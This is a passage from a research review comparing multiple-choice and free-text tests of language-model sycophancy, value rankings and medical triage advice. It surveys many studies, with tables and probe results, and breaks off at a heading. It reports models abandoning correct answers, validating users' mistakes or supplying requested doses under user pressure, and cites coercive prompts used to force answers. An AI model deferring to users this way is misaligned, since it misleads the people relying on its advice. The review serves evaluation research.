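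Instructions can change the score as much as the answer format does. In an additional experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a long instruction before the patient-style messages. It told the model to reason like a frontline clinician, separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care, and choose one of four levels of care. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. Both Claude models did slightly worse when they could reason at length before answering, mostly because they became too cautious about patients who reported only symptoms. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

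None of these tests used ChatGPT Health itself, so they leave out whatever OpenAI adds to the product, which can matter for safety. In the original study, a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared below answers for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and recording only a letter from A to D would have missed whether the banner appeared. The free-text tests also ended after one reply, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient replies the most important experiment missing from this research.

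The format comparison also used only the variants without a friend's comment, which leaves out the part of the original study closest to deference. It therefore can't show whether reassurance would weaken a model's written advice as much as it changed Opus 4.6's letters. To test this, someone could give Opus the existing 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette again, without the answer instructions, and have doctors record whether each reply still tells the patient to check his ketones immediately and when to go to the emergency room.

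## Value priorities in questionnaires and in written advice

A patient who dislikes hospitals may want to stay at home even though this can put him at risk, so an adviser has to weigh his wishes against his safety. A model that ranks the user's autonomy above preventing harm will help with risky plans more readily than a model with the opposite ranking. Researchers usually measure such priorities with questionnaires or choices between two actions. The results predict deference in written advice only if the model keeps the same priorities when writing it.

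### From choosing an action to helping a user

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate et al., 2025) introduces ConflictScope, which compares the values a model favors in multiple-choice answers with those it favors in replies to requests for help. The tester supplies a list of values, and a language model writes scenarios in which two of them conflict, with one action that favors each. In the multiple-choice version, the model under test picks an action. In the open-ended version, another model plays a user who asks for help in the same scenario, and a judge decides which value the reply favors. Each version produces a ranking of the values over many scenarios.

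Models rank values differently in questionnaires and in written advice. When models write their own answers instead of choosing between two options, *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift from "protective" values, such as preventing harm, to "personal" values, such as respecting the user's autonomy. In the antibiotics case, a model might pick "decline to suggest a dose" over "respect the user's decision and suggest one", yet supply the dose with a warning when someone with a cold asks how much to take.

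If this shift is general, multiple choice underestimates how often models go along with users. Gringras found the opposite on opinion questions, but there a reply counted as independent if it set out both sides. A reply that gives a requested dose with a warning, however, still does what the user asked.

But an adviser can respect a user's autonomy without being sycophantic, for example by saying that amoxicillin does nothing for a cold and still leaving the decision to the user. A ranking of values shows which value the model favored, but not whether the model corrected the user, which is closer to what ELEPHANT tries to measure. The two versions of ConflictScope also differ in whether the model judges a situation from outside or responds to someone in it who wants something from the model. The user's presence could cause the shift even if the model still had answer options to choose from.

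### Forcing a political opinion

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raised similar doubts about political questionnaires in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, before ConflictScope existed. They studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options.

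Without such a prompt, many models didn't pick an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models argued both sides in 63 and plainly refused in only 6.

Röttger and colleagues then made the prompts increasingly forceful, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80% of the time, while the GPT-4 models still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included threats of bad consequences. Which models appear to have political opinions therefore depends partly on how forcefully the prompt demands an answer.

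In the last experiment, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. The prompt still required a clear stance, so the main differences from the multiple-choice test were the missing options and the writing task. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in prose on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Errors by the judge that labeled the texts can't explain this, since its labels matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample.

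A one-way change suggests that these models tended to agree with whatever statement came with the options. That would matter in a test of deference, because a model with this tendency would seem to side with any user who held the stated view. Small changes to the wording of the multiple-choice prompt also produced contradictory answers, on 14 propositions for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the kind of use that matters and limiting any claim about their values to that setting.

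Adding a neutral option can also change how well one test predicts another. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values mattered more in the abstract, then had them choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They used each set of answers to rank 16 values. With forced choices in both tests, the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings was about 0.2. When the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences went into the ranking.

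Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. These models chose neutral answers so often that few decisions were left for ranking their values, so the low correlations don't mean that their values reversed. The same problem may arise in written advice, where a model can always answer "it depends". A forced choice between actions may produce a clear ranking from a model that would seldom recommend either action in prose.

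### Changing only the answer format

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of format, because it uses the same situations in three formats. It tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own short answer without seeing those responses. Each also completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about values, unrelated to the situations.

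Chetvergov and colleagues measured how strongly each set of answers emphasized ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, conformity, benevolence and self-direction (independent thought and action). They then checked whether a model's values ranked in the same order in each format. The table gives the median rank correlations for the configurations with enough usable data, 17 for the first three rows and 14 for the last.

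| Formats compared | Same situations? | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | Yes | 0.73 |
| Choices and written answers | Yes | 0.50 |
| Ratings and written answers | Yes | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and written answers | No | 0.04 |

These correlations compare ten values within one model, so they don't show whether different models would rank in the same order. The first three rows suggest that changing the format weakens the match but doesn't eliminate it. In the last row, where the questions also change, there is almost no match.

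GLM-4.7's answers to a single situation show how the formats can diverge. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it chose between pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own written answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Some of the drop from 0.73 to 0.50 may come from the scoring. The profiles for ratings and choices come from the same prepared responses, which makes them more alike, whereas a scorer has to find the values in each new written answer. The main scorer found no values in almost half of the written answers, while another found several in nearly all of them. Three people who labeled 200 answers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.415).

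Chetvergov and colleagues decided beforehand that they would claim two formats shared one profile only if at least 80% of the data was usable in every collection. No configuration met that standard for comparisons of values across formats. They therefore conclude that their evidence doesn't support merging questionnaires, choices and written answers into one profile, but that it also doesn't prove the models lack a single set of priorities.

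Another result suggests more continuity between models' choices and their written advice. Chetvergov and colleagues later asked each model to choose between its own written answer and the prepared responses, again in both orders. They scored +1 if it chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prepared one both times, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. All 17 configurations with enough data chose their own answers more often, with a median score of 0.79. A model with that score chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons.

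A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its written advice partly because the options leave out what it would have said. For example, a deference test might offer only "agree with the user" and "refuse to help" when the model would usually give a warning and then help. However, a model may also prefer its own answer to the listed options because that answer is fuller or closer to its usual style, so this preference doesn't show that the model applies the same values in both formats.

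*STONIC* also gives little support to the shift toward personal values that ConflictScope found. Self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the models' choices, but benevolence and security did in their written answers. Security is a protective value, and self-direction is probably the closest of the ten values to user autonomy. However, the measures aren't equivalent, and the shift may depend on a user asking for help, which no simulated user does in *STONIC*.

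### Short decisions and long answers

The length of an answer may also matter. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They tested small models from five families, before and after assistant training. In one dilemma, a woman called Emma is deciding whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing is linked to values such as honesty and courage, and staying silent to values such as privacy and independence.

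For the short answers, the model only picked an action. Nair and Wang rated the values with an algorithm designed for team games, treating each value as a player and each action as a team. If a model usually picks the action that favors privacy, whatever other values are involved, privacy gets a high rating.

For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for its preferred values first. GPT-4o labeled the values in each argument, and the score for a value depended on how early it first appeared:

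preference = −average of (position of the first argument with the value ÷ number of arguments)

If privacy first appears in the third of ten arguments in one answer and in the seventh of ten in another, its score is −0.5. A value that always appears in the first of ten arguments scores higher, at −0.1.

Preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Assistant training improved the match somewhat, though Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B remained inconsistent. Among the long answers, preferences from 5 arguments also matched those from 10 or 20 poorly, while those from 10 and 20 were closer to each other. The weak correlation between short and long answers may be due as much to unstable measurement as to the difference between choosing and writing.

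This study uses the same dilemmas in both formats but changes the scoring along with the format. It scores short answers using the dataset's own value labels and long answers using GPT-4o's interpretation of the text. The order of arguments is also an odd proxy for advice, because a model can present the case for privacy first and still recommend disclosure, and few users ask an adviser to sort arguments by personal preference.

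### Changing the situation as well

Other studies compare abstract questionnaires with realistic situations, so a mismatch can't be attributed to the answer format alone. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column. Each query came with five plausible replies, and earlier research had established which values people associated with them. Song and colleagues measured the probability eight open models assigned to each reply, then compared the resulting ranking of values with the one from a questionnaire.

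The average rank correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.74 between two questionnaires about the same values. Across models, the correlation ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen model to 0.72 for another. The replies were fixed, so the models never wrote freely, but no judge was needed.

Song and colleagues also found that questionnaires and everyday replies are related in people, since participants identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire results. The weak link in models therefore needs another explanation, and Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. A model can recognize that an item is about kindness and give the desirable answer, but a question about a difficult relative contains fewer such clues.

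*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten recent models a questionnaire and then concrete conflicts to respond to, such as whether a government should collect everyone's data to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o scored the answers for each value on a six-point scale. The table shows the values with the clearest changes, after adjusting for each model's average score.

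| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflicts | Models changing in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (concern for all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The rise in self-direction and the fall in conformity partly resemble the shift in ConflictScope, but tradition rose in every model, and security neither rose nor fell in a majority of models. Power fell in nine of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested but rose in all eight that Song and colleagues tested, although both teams started from the same questionnaire. Because the direction of the shift varies between studies, a tester can't correct questionnaire scores by adding a standard amount for each value.

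Changing the situation can alter the results even when the items still have fixed answer options. Contreras tested the same behaviors with direct self-descriptions and with short scenarios that had four possible responses. The 25 models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. Switching between closed formats within the same scenarios, however, can matter little. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters who either chose one of three ways to handle their emotions or rated all three. The links between a character's personality and its strategy were largely the same in both formats.

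Self-descriptions are a special case because the model has to report on its own conduct. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' multiple-choice accounts of their typical behavior with what they did in everyday tasks. In 96.4% of responses, the models reported that they explicitly admit mistakes. This was the most common answer for all 14 models, but the most common observed behavior for only one.

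A model's account of its own behavior may reveal little about that model in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (scores of 0.35 and 0.24, respectively). A developer who asks a model how often it gives in to users may therefore learn how assistants in general are supposed to behave rather than how that model does behave. Sycophancy tests that present a mistaken user avoid this problem, whichever answer format they use, because they don't rely on the model's description of itself.

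### Evidence of consistency

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found closer agreement between formats. They asked models over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and used Llama 3 to judge which side each written answer took. Their measure of inconsistency runs from 0, for identical answers, to about 0.46, for a complete reversal between support and opposition.

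Models with at least 34 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) gave relatively consistent answers across question formats, rewordings and translations. On related questions about the same topic, Llama 3's average inconsistency was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human participants, though the participants answered only multiple-choice questions. Most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice.

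Moore and colleagues may have found more consistency than Röttger and colleagues partly because they used larger models. Röttger and colleagues' open-ended comparison covered only Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Llama 3, for example, had an inconsistency of about 0.4 on euthanasia but 0 on women's rights. People often seek advice on questions without an agreed answer, so an average that includes uncontroversial topics may overstate how well multiple-choice answers predict the advice models give.

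Another defense of fixed options is that the real problem is abstraction. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *GYROval* for short, concrete scenarios with two reasonable actions, instead of ratings of abstract statements. Such scenarios force a trade-off and give the model fewer clues about the desirable answer. The model has to advise a person in some of their 224 scenarios and act or judge in others.

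The ranking of 20 models was fairly stable across topics and these roles, and for 11 of the models it was also stable in Russian and at a different randomness setting. The scores themselves sometimes changed by more than 20% of the scale. Part of the ranking's stability may come from a consistent tendency to choose options by position, because the options always appeared in the same order and the answer that counted toward the score was usually second.

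*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that forced choices between pairs also remained stable when the wording, answer labels and language changed. But stability within one format doesn't show that the choices predict behavior in another. Didenko and colleagues didn't compare their scenarios with written advice, and in *STONIC*, where the choices were also between concrete actions, they matched written answers only moderately. That match was still far better than the questionnaire's, which supports Didenko and colleagues' preference for scenarios, although scenarios can't replace a test of written replies.

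The most direct evidence for deference comes from politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models move toward a user's apparent political position in both five-point multiple-choice and open-text responses. The study varied the user's vocabulary ("undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants"), the assumptions in the question, and a short biography of the user.

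The vocabulary and assumptions in a question moved every model toward the user's side in both formats. All 40 comparisons (ten models, two formats and two kinds of signal) were statistically significant, and 38 remained so under a stricter test that allowed for similarities between questions on the same topic. Averaged over both formats, the gap between opposing versions of a question was 0.74 points on the five-point scale for vocabulary and 1.14 for assumptions. Vocabulary alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (those available to download) and 4.2% for closed ones.

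Multiple-choice results therefore correctly predicted that models would move toward the user in open text, but they are less useful for predicting how far. Assumptions had a particularly strong effect in open text, but the two versions presented them differently. In multiple choice, the model rated a loaded statement, whereas in open text it answered a question that took the assumption for granted. The open-text version is closer to how people ask for advice.

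## Why the format changes the answer, and in which direction

The models Gringras tested looked less deferential in prose than in multiple choice, while those Gupta and colleagues audited looked more deferential. A cause that always works in the same direction could not produce both results. Removing the options changes several things, some of which raise measured deference while others lower it.

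### Options that supply the answer

A list of options contains the right answer, so a model can pick it without being able to produce it. On the hard mathematics problems that Chandak and colleagues used, the multiple-choice result often disagreed with the checked written answer. In 85% of those disagreements, the model chose the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it had no options to choose from.

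They also tried showing the options one at a time, so that the model had to accept the right answer and reject each wrong one. It succeeded on about 50% of the problems, close to its written score of about 52%. Comparing the options side by side therefore seems to produce most of the inflation. But the model often passed different problems on the one-at-a-time and written tests (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.43), so the one-at-a-time test predicted the overall written score much better than it predicted success on individual problems.

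A model can also notice a mistake when its answer isn't among the listed options, a signal that open-ended questions don't provide. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually start by solving a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their answer isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one.

In a deference test, these effects can hide yielding only when a question has a right answer. The audit's factual questions have one, but few of Gringras's opinion questions do.

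### The flattering answer on display

The options also show the model a flattering answer, which it doesn't see when writing freely. Gringras suggests this as a possible reason for the 19.6-point gap on sycophancy questions but did not test it. Reply length doesn't explain the gap, because sycophantic and independent written answers were almost equally long on average.

A user can also name a flattering answer in a free-form prompt, and Gupta and colleagues found that this raised agreement in both formats. But the user in their audit endorsed the answer, whereas a multiple-choice list only displays it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines whether models follow a wrong claim because the user makes it or because it is in the prompt. In one condition, the user and an outside source back different wrong options. In another, the user can't see the model's answer, which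 should matter if deference is approval-seeking.

Someone could test Gringras's suggestion directly by describing both positions in the question but still asking for a written reply. If agreement rose to the multiple-choice level, seeing the flattering answer would be enough to explain the gap. If agreement stayed low, the more likely cause would be the need to choose, or the scoring.

### Letters and positions

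A model may be more likely to choose a certain letter or position regardless of what the option says. Gringras cites earlier work in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13 to 75%. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of survey questions in which models' answers moved toward random choice after the researchers adjusted for these biases.

The size of the problem depends on how the tester reads the answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how people in the US and Germany had answered political surveys. They reversed the order of the options, added or removed their letters, and checked whether each prediction stayed the same. The table gives the agreement for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

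| How the researchers obtained the answer | Agreement across layouts |
|---|---|
| Most probable first token | 0.27 |
| Output restricted to one valid option | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classified | 0.76 |

A forced choice can therefore be almost as stable as prose if the tester doesn't rely on the first token. The restricted output also matched people's real answers best overall, so free writing isn't always more accurate. However, the models were predicting other people's opinions, which is a different task from giving advice.

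In a deference test, a model's preference for one letter has little effect on the average if the user's option appears equally often in each position. But if the user's option is always A, a model that picks A 60% of the time regardless of content will appear to agree with 60% of users.

### No room to reason

An instruction to answer with one letter often stops the model from reasoning first. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares answers with and without written reasoning. On questions with known answers, reasoning reduced agreement in every model tested when the user wrote "I really like" before a wrong option. When the user challenged the model's answer and asked whether it was sure, reasoning helped some models and made little difference to others. A letter-only test may therefore show a model following a stated preference more than it would in a reply where it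 can reason.

The effect of the letter-only instruction varies more. Gupta and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions that asked for only a letter with questions that didn't. The instruction raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers from 59.5% to 73.2%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's rate from 5.0% to zero. Lack of room to reply can't fully explain Llama's increase, because even with the instruction, its typical reply to the user's objection was 284 characters long.

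Instructions also affect results in free-form tests. Llama's rate of abandoning right answers was 54.7% when Gupta and colleagues put a request for a concise reply in the user's objection, and 42.8% when they put it in the original question instead.

### One label for a mixed view

Multiple choice reduces a graded view to one label, so a small influence can change the recorded answer while a larger one can leave it unchanged. In prose, a model can hedge or take no side. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check of another values benchmark, in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 showed no clear preference. A two-option test would have recorded a preference each time.

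Gringras ran a small test that helps separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of seeing the options. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered ten social-bias questions in prose, with an instruction to choose a person. The judge rated 12 of the 20 answers safe, compared with 15 in multiple choice and all 20 in ordinary prose. This suggests that requiring a choice can lower scores even without a list of options. The evidence is weak because Gringras selected the questions using earlier multiple-choice results, and the judge rated some replies safe that had refused to choose.

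The freedom to stay noncommittal also explains little of the gap on the full set of social-bias questions. About four fifths of that gap came from questions where the description did give the answer. On these questions, the models scored 99.3% in prose and 91.1% in multiple choice, so either the options or the scoring must have had some other effect.

### How the judge reads prose

A lenient judge makes written replies look less deferential, and a strict one makes them look more so:

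measured independence = true independence × share of independent replies passed + true deference × share of deferential replies passed

Suppose Gringras's models were as deferential in prose as in multiple choice, with a true independence of 33.7%. Even a judge that passed every independent reply would have to pass 29.6% of the deferential ones to produce the measured score:

33.7 + (66.3 × 0.296) = 53.3

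About 37% of the passed replies would then be deferential, or roughly 7 in a sample of 20. Gringras reviewed 20 passed replies and would reach that number only by counting all the balanced and hedged ones as deferential.

Whether balanced replies should count as sycophantic depends on the definition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts a reply as sycophantic if it avoids taking a stance by deferring to the user's judgment when the user needs critical engagement, or if it hedges on a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. A balanced reply could therefore pass Gringras's test and fail one based on these criteria.

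On factual questions, judges err in both directions. When Chandak and colleagues gave strong judges no reference answer, more than 80% of the judges' errors were passing replies that people had marked wrong. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, the judge's errors were usually failing replies that were correct.

### Inside three triage models

These comparisons don't show whether the format changes a model's understanding of a question or only its answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues investigated this in a companion triage study of three small open models. Each model received the 60 vignettes as patient messages, either alone or followed by instructions to choose a letter from A to D. Accuracy with free text was 16.7 points higher for Gemma 3 4B, 10 points lower for Gemma 3 12B, and 6.7 points lower for Qwen3-8B. Chance could easily explain the Qwen3-8B difference.

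In 14 cases, the 4B model gave an acceptable answer only in prose. It made the same error in the letter test each time, choosing B (a doctor in the next few weeks) when the answer was C (a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated the letter test with all 23 other assignments of the four letters to the four levels of care. The model kept its original choice of care level in about 64% of the new runs, whichever letter that level had, so it wasn't favoring B as a letter. But its average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it had scored in prose.

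Most of the apparent benefit of prose therefore came from removing one particular pairing of letters and care levels. The other two models lost 2 to 3 points when the letters changed, so the pairing can't explain why they did better with letters than in prose.

Conditional advice explains little of the difference either. Both judges found that the 12B model made its recommendation depend on missing information in only four cases. In one, it told a patient with an abnormal blood test to seek follow-up within a week, a month or six months, depending on how abnormal the values were. When the judges had to choose a letter, they picked B, which matched the answer key.

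Fraile Navarro and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. In each model, they selected three features that responded to medical text but rarely to other text. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the features' activity to predict whether emergency care was an acceptable answer for a case.

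The ROC-AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen emergency case higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the ROC-AUC over the text of the case and at the last token before the model starts to answer.

| Model | Case text, letter | Case text, prose | Last token, letter | Last token, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
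| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The probe detected urgency equally well in both formats when applied to the models' activity over the case text. This shows that the models had information about urgency, but the match between formats was almost inevitable because language models process text from left to right. Instructions that come after the case can't change the activity over the case text.

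At the last token before the letter, the three medical features were inactive in all 60 cases in every model. The features most active there responded mainly to the answer instructions. In the two Gemma models, such features accounted for over 91% of the direct influence the method could measure on the letters. For the 12B model, another tool translated the internal activity at that point into short descriptions. All 60 were mainly about the quiz format and mentioned medicine only secondarily.

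These findings support the view that the format affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. They don't show that the inactive medical features cause wrong answers, because the urgency signal also weakened before free-text answers, and the medical features weren't among the 20 most active there either. In Qwen3-8B, the probe did no better than chance at the last token, but the model chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, so it must have used information that the probe couldn't detect.

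A causal test also found almost no effect. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed or counteracted format-related activity in the 4B model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. These interventions were small compared with the model's total activity, so a larger one might change more answers. The comparison at the last token has another weakness, because a model answering with a letter must select its answer there, while one writing prose can select its recommendation several sentences later.

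### Putting the options back

Gringras came closer to testing the causal effect of the options themselves. The question-splitting system usually included the options only in the final step, but Gringras made a version that added them to every smaller question, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 100 social-bias questions and 100 questions about common misconceptions. The table shows how many of the 200 they got right.

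| Model | Single call | Split, options dropped | Split, options restored | Lost score recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0 |

The last column is the improvement divided by the original loss. For Opus 4.6, this is (186 − 157) ÷ (189 − 157), or 29 of the 32 lost answers. The estimates are imprecise, especially for GPT-5.2, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 67%.

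Missing options are therefore a likely cause of much of the loss in four models, but not in Llama 4. However, the note in the restored version also changed the instructions, so it could account for some of the recovery. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause the loss. When Gringras separately asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

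Removing the options from whole questions had raised scores on these same two benchmarks, so the opposite effect here may seem odd. It probably arose because the split system still had to choose a letter at the end, by matching the options to partial answers that the model had written without seeing them. Removing the options may do little harm when the written reply is the final product, but a lot when a later step needs a letter. Gringras didn't restore the options on sycophancy questions, so their effect on deference in such a system is unknown.

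### When forced choice hides a failure and when it exaggerates one

A multiple-choice answer can record agreement, but it misses other forms of deference. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire on which people rate conversations with chatbots, separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with negative perceptions of the chatbot, and excitement with positive ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes two more forms, leaving out an uncomfortable concern and matching the user's certainty.

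A test that ends after one answer can also miss the effect of repeated pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. In a single turn, appeals to authority swayed them more than social pressure did, but the order reversed when the pressure continued over several turns. A single-turn test could mislead a developer about which kind of pressure to guard against. Multiple-choice tests don't have to have this limitation, since a tester can ask for a new letter after every turn.

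The table lists conditions under which forced choice could hide or exaggerate a failure. The last column marks experiments that measured something other than deference.

| Condition | Effect of forced choice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure lies in tone | Hides it | Retelling a conflict in the third person barely changed one-word verdicts but greatly reduced written validation (Cheng and colleagues) | Shown by experiment |
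| The reply accepts the user's framing | Hides it | Models often do this in written advice, but no matched test with options exists | Conjecture |
| The reply omits a concern | Hides it | A letter can't record an omission, but no matched test exists | Conjecture |
| The failure appears in later turns | Hides it if the test stops after one answer | Assistants sided with 22% of users after one reply and 71% after five (Nogueira and colleagues) | Shown by experiment, in prose |
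| The options supply the right answer | Hides it | Models pass questions with options that they fail in writing (Chandak and colleagues) | Shown by experiment for knowledge; conjecture for deference |
| The letters are paired badly with the answers | Exaggerates it | New pairings raised one model's accuracy by 14.8 points (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | Shown by experiment for triage; conjecture for deference |
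| The model can't reason before choosing | Exaggerates it | Reasoning reduced agreement with a wrong option the user liked (*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*) | Shown by experiment |
| No option fits the model's view | Exaggerates it | Demanding a choice lowered scores in a test with 20 answers (Gringras) | Conjecture |
| The flattering option is on display | Exaggerates it | Gringras suggested this but did not test it | Conjecture |
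| The prompt forbids questions | Exaggerates it | Adding such a ban to a forced-letter triage prompt left the score at 5 out of 10 | Conjecture |

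## Other ways to test deference, and how to check that one predicts another

Testers can solve some of these problems while keeping fixed options. If the list includes "it depends" or "I would ask first", a model doesn't have to take a side it wouldn't take in prose, and a program can still score the answer. But a model may pick the extra option whenever a question is hard, as many did when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in their dilemmas. A follow-up question can catch this. If a model says that whether to use antibiotics depends on the illness, the tester can add that the patient has an ordinary cold and ask again, and a model that still answers "it depends" is avoiding the question.

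Models can also overlook the extra option, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet often did in the false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues. Picking "I would ask first" from a list is also easier than thinking of the right question, so it doesn't show that the model would ask a patient anything.

### Reference answers and physicians' rubrics

When a question has a correct answer, a judge can compare a written reply with it. Chandak and colleagues found that even small models do this reliably. To test deference, the judge should also receive the user's mistaken answer. It can then label each reply as correct, as adopting the user's mistake or as neither, so that ordinary errors don't count as deference. This method takes little more work than multiple choice, but most requests for advice have no single correct answer. It also misses replies that get the fact right but go along with the user's plan anyway,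 such as one that says amoxicillin won't cure a cold and then gives a dose.

Expert rubrics cover more of a reply. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and criteria that 262 physicians wrote. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a model judge decides which ones a reply meets:

score = points earned ÷ total of all positive points

The table applies this to a patient who wants to take leftover amoxicillin for a cold. The criteria, points and replies are hypothetical.

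| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics don't help with a cold | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Advises against taking the leftover pills | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests ways to relieve the symptoms | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gives a dose of amoxicillin | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 12 of 23 (52%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Reply 2 does not correct the mistaken belief, but it scores almost as well as the reply that does. To measure deference, a tester would have to report the first two criteria separately. Rubrics like this also take up physicians' time, and another physician may reject the standard, as happened with the asthma patient in the triage dispute.

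### Questions, assertions and scripted objections

Another approach varies what the user says and lets the model reply freely. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares yes-or-no questions with statements of the same content. In the antibiotics case, "Do antibiotics shorten a cold?" would become "Antibiotics shorten a cold", "I believe that antibiotics shorten a cold" or "I am convinced that antibiotics shorten a cold". The researchers wrote ten such variants per question, some of which negated the claim or attributed it to "the user" instead of "I". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine.

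Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and statements produced 24 percentage points more. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Rewriting a statement as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did.

The design gives the tester a natural version of each prompt without the user's opinion. But questions may score near zero partly because a user who only asks has taken no position for the model to agree with. The prompts were also single synthetic messages about matters with no clear correct answer, so the 24-point result may not apply to factual mistakes or longer conversations.

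A tester can script the user's next message to test a model under pressure. Scripts make results easy to reproduce. When Gupta and colleagues repeated one of their multiple-choice experiments with fresh samples, every comparison was within a point of the first run. Nogueira and colleagues found that conversations with a simulated user who improvises are harder to reproduce.

Small details of a script's wording can affect the result. Deleting the word "CONCISE" from the user's objection lowered Qwen2.5-3B's rate of abandoning right answers from 43.5% to 30.7%, but left Qwen3-4B's near 1%. Gupta and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing such a test first check whether all the scripts name an answer, whether each instruction is in the same turn, and whether the results separate right answers lost from wrong answers corrected.

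### Automated auditors

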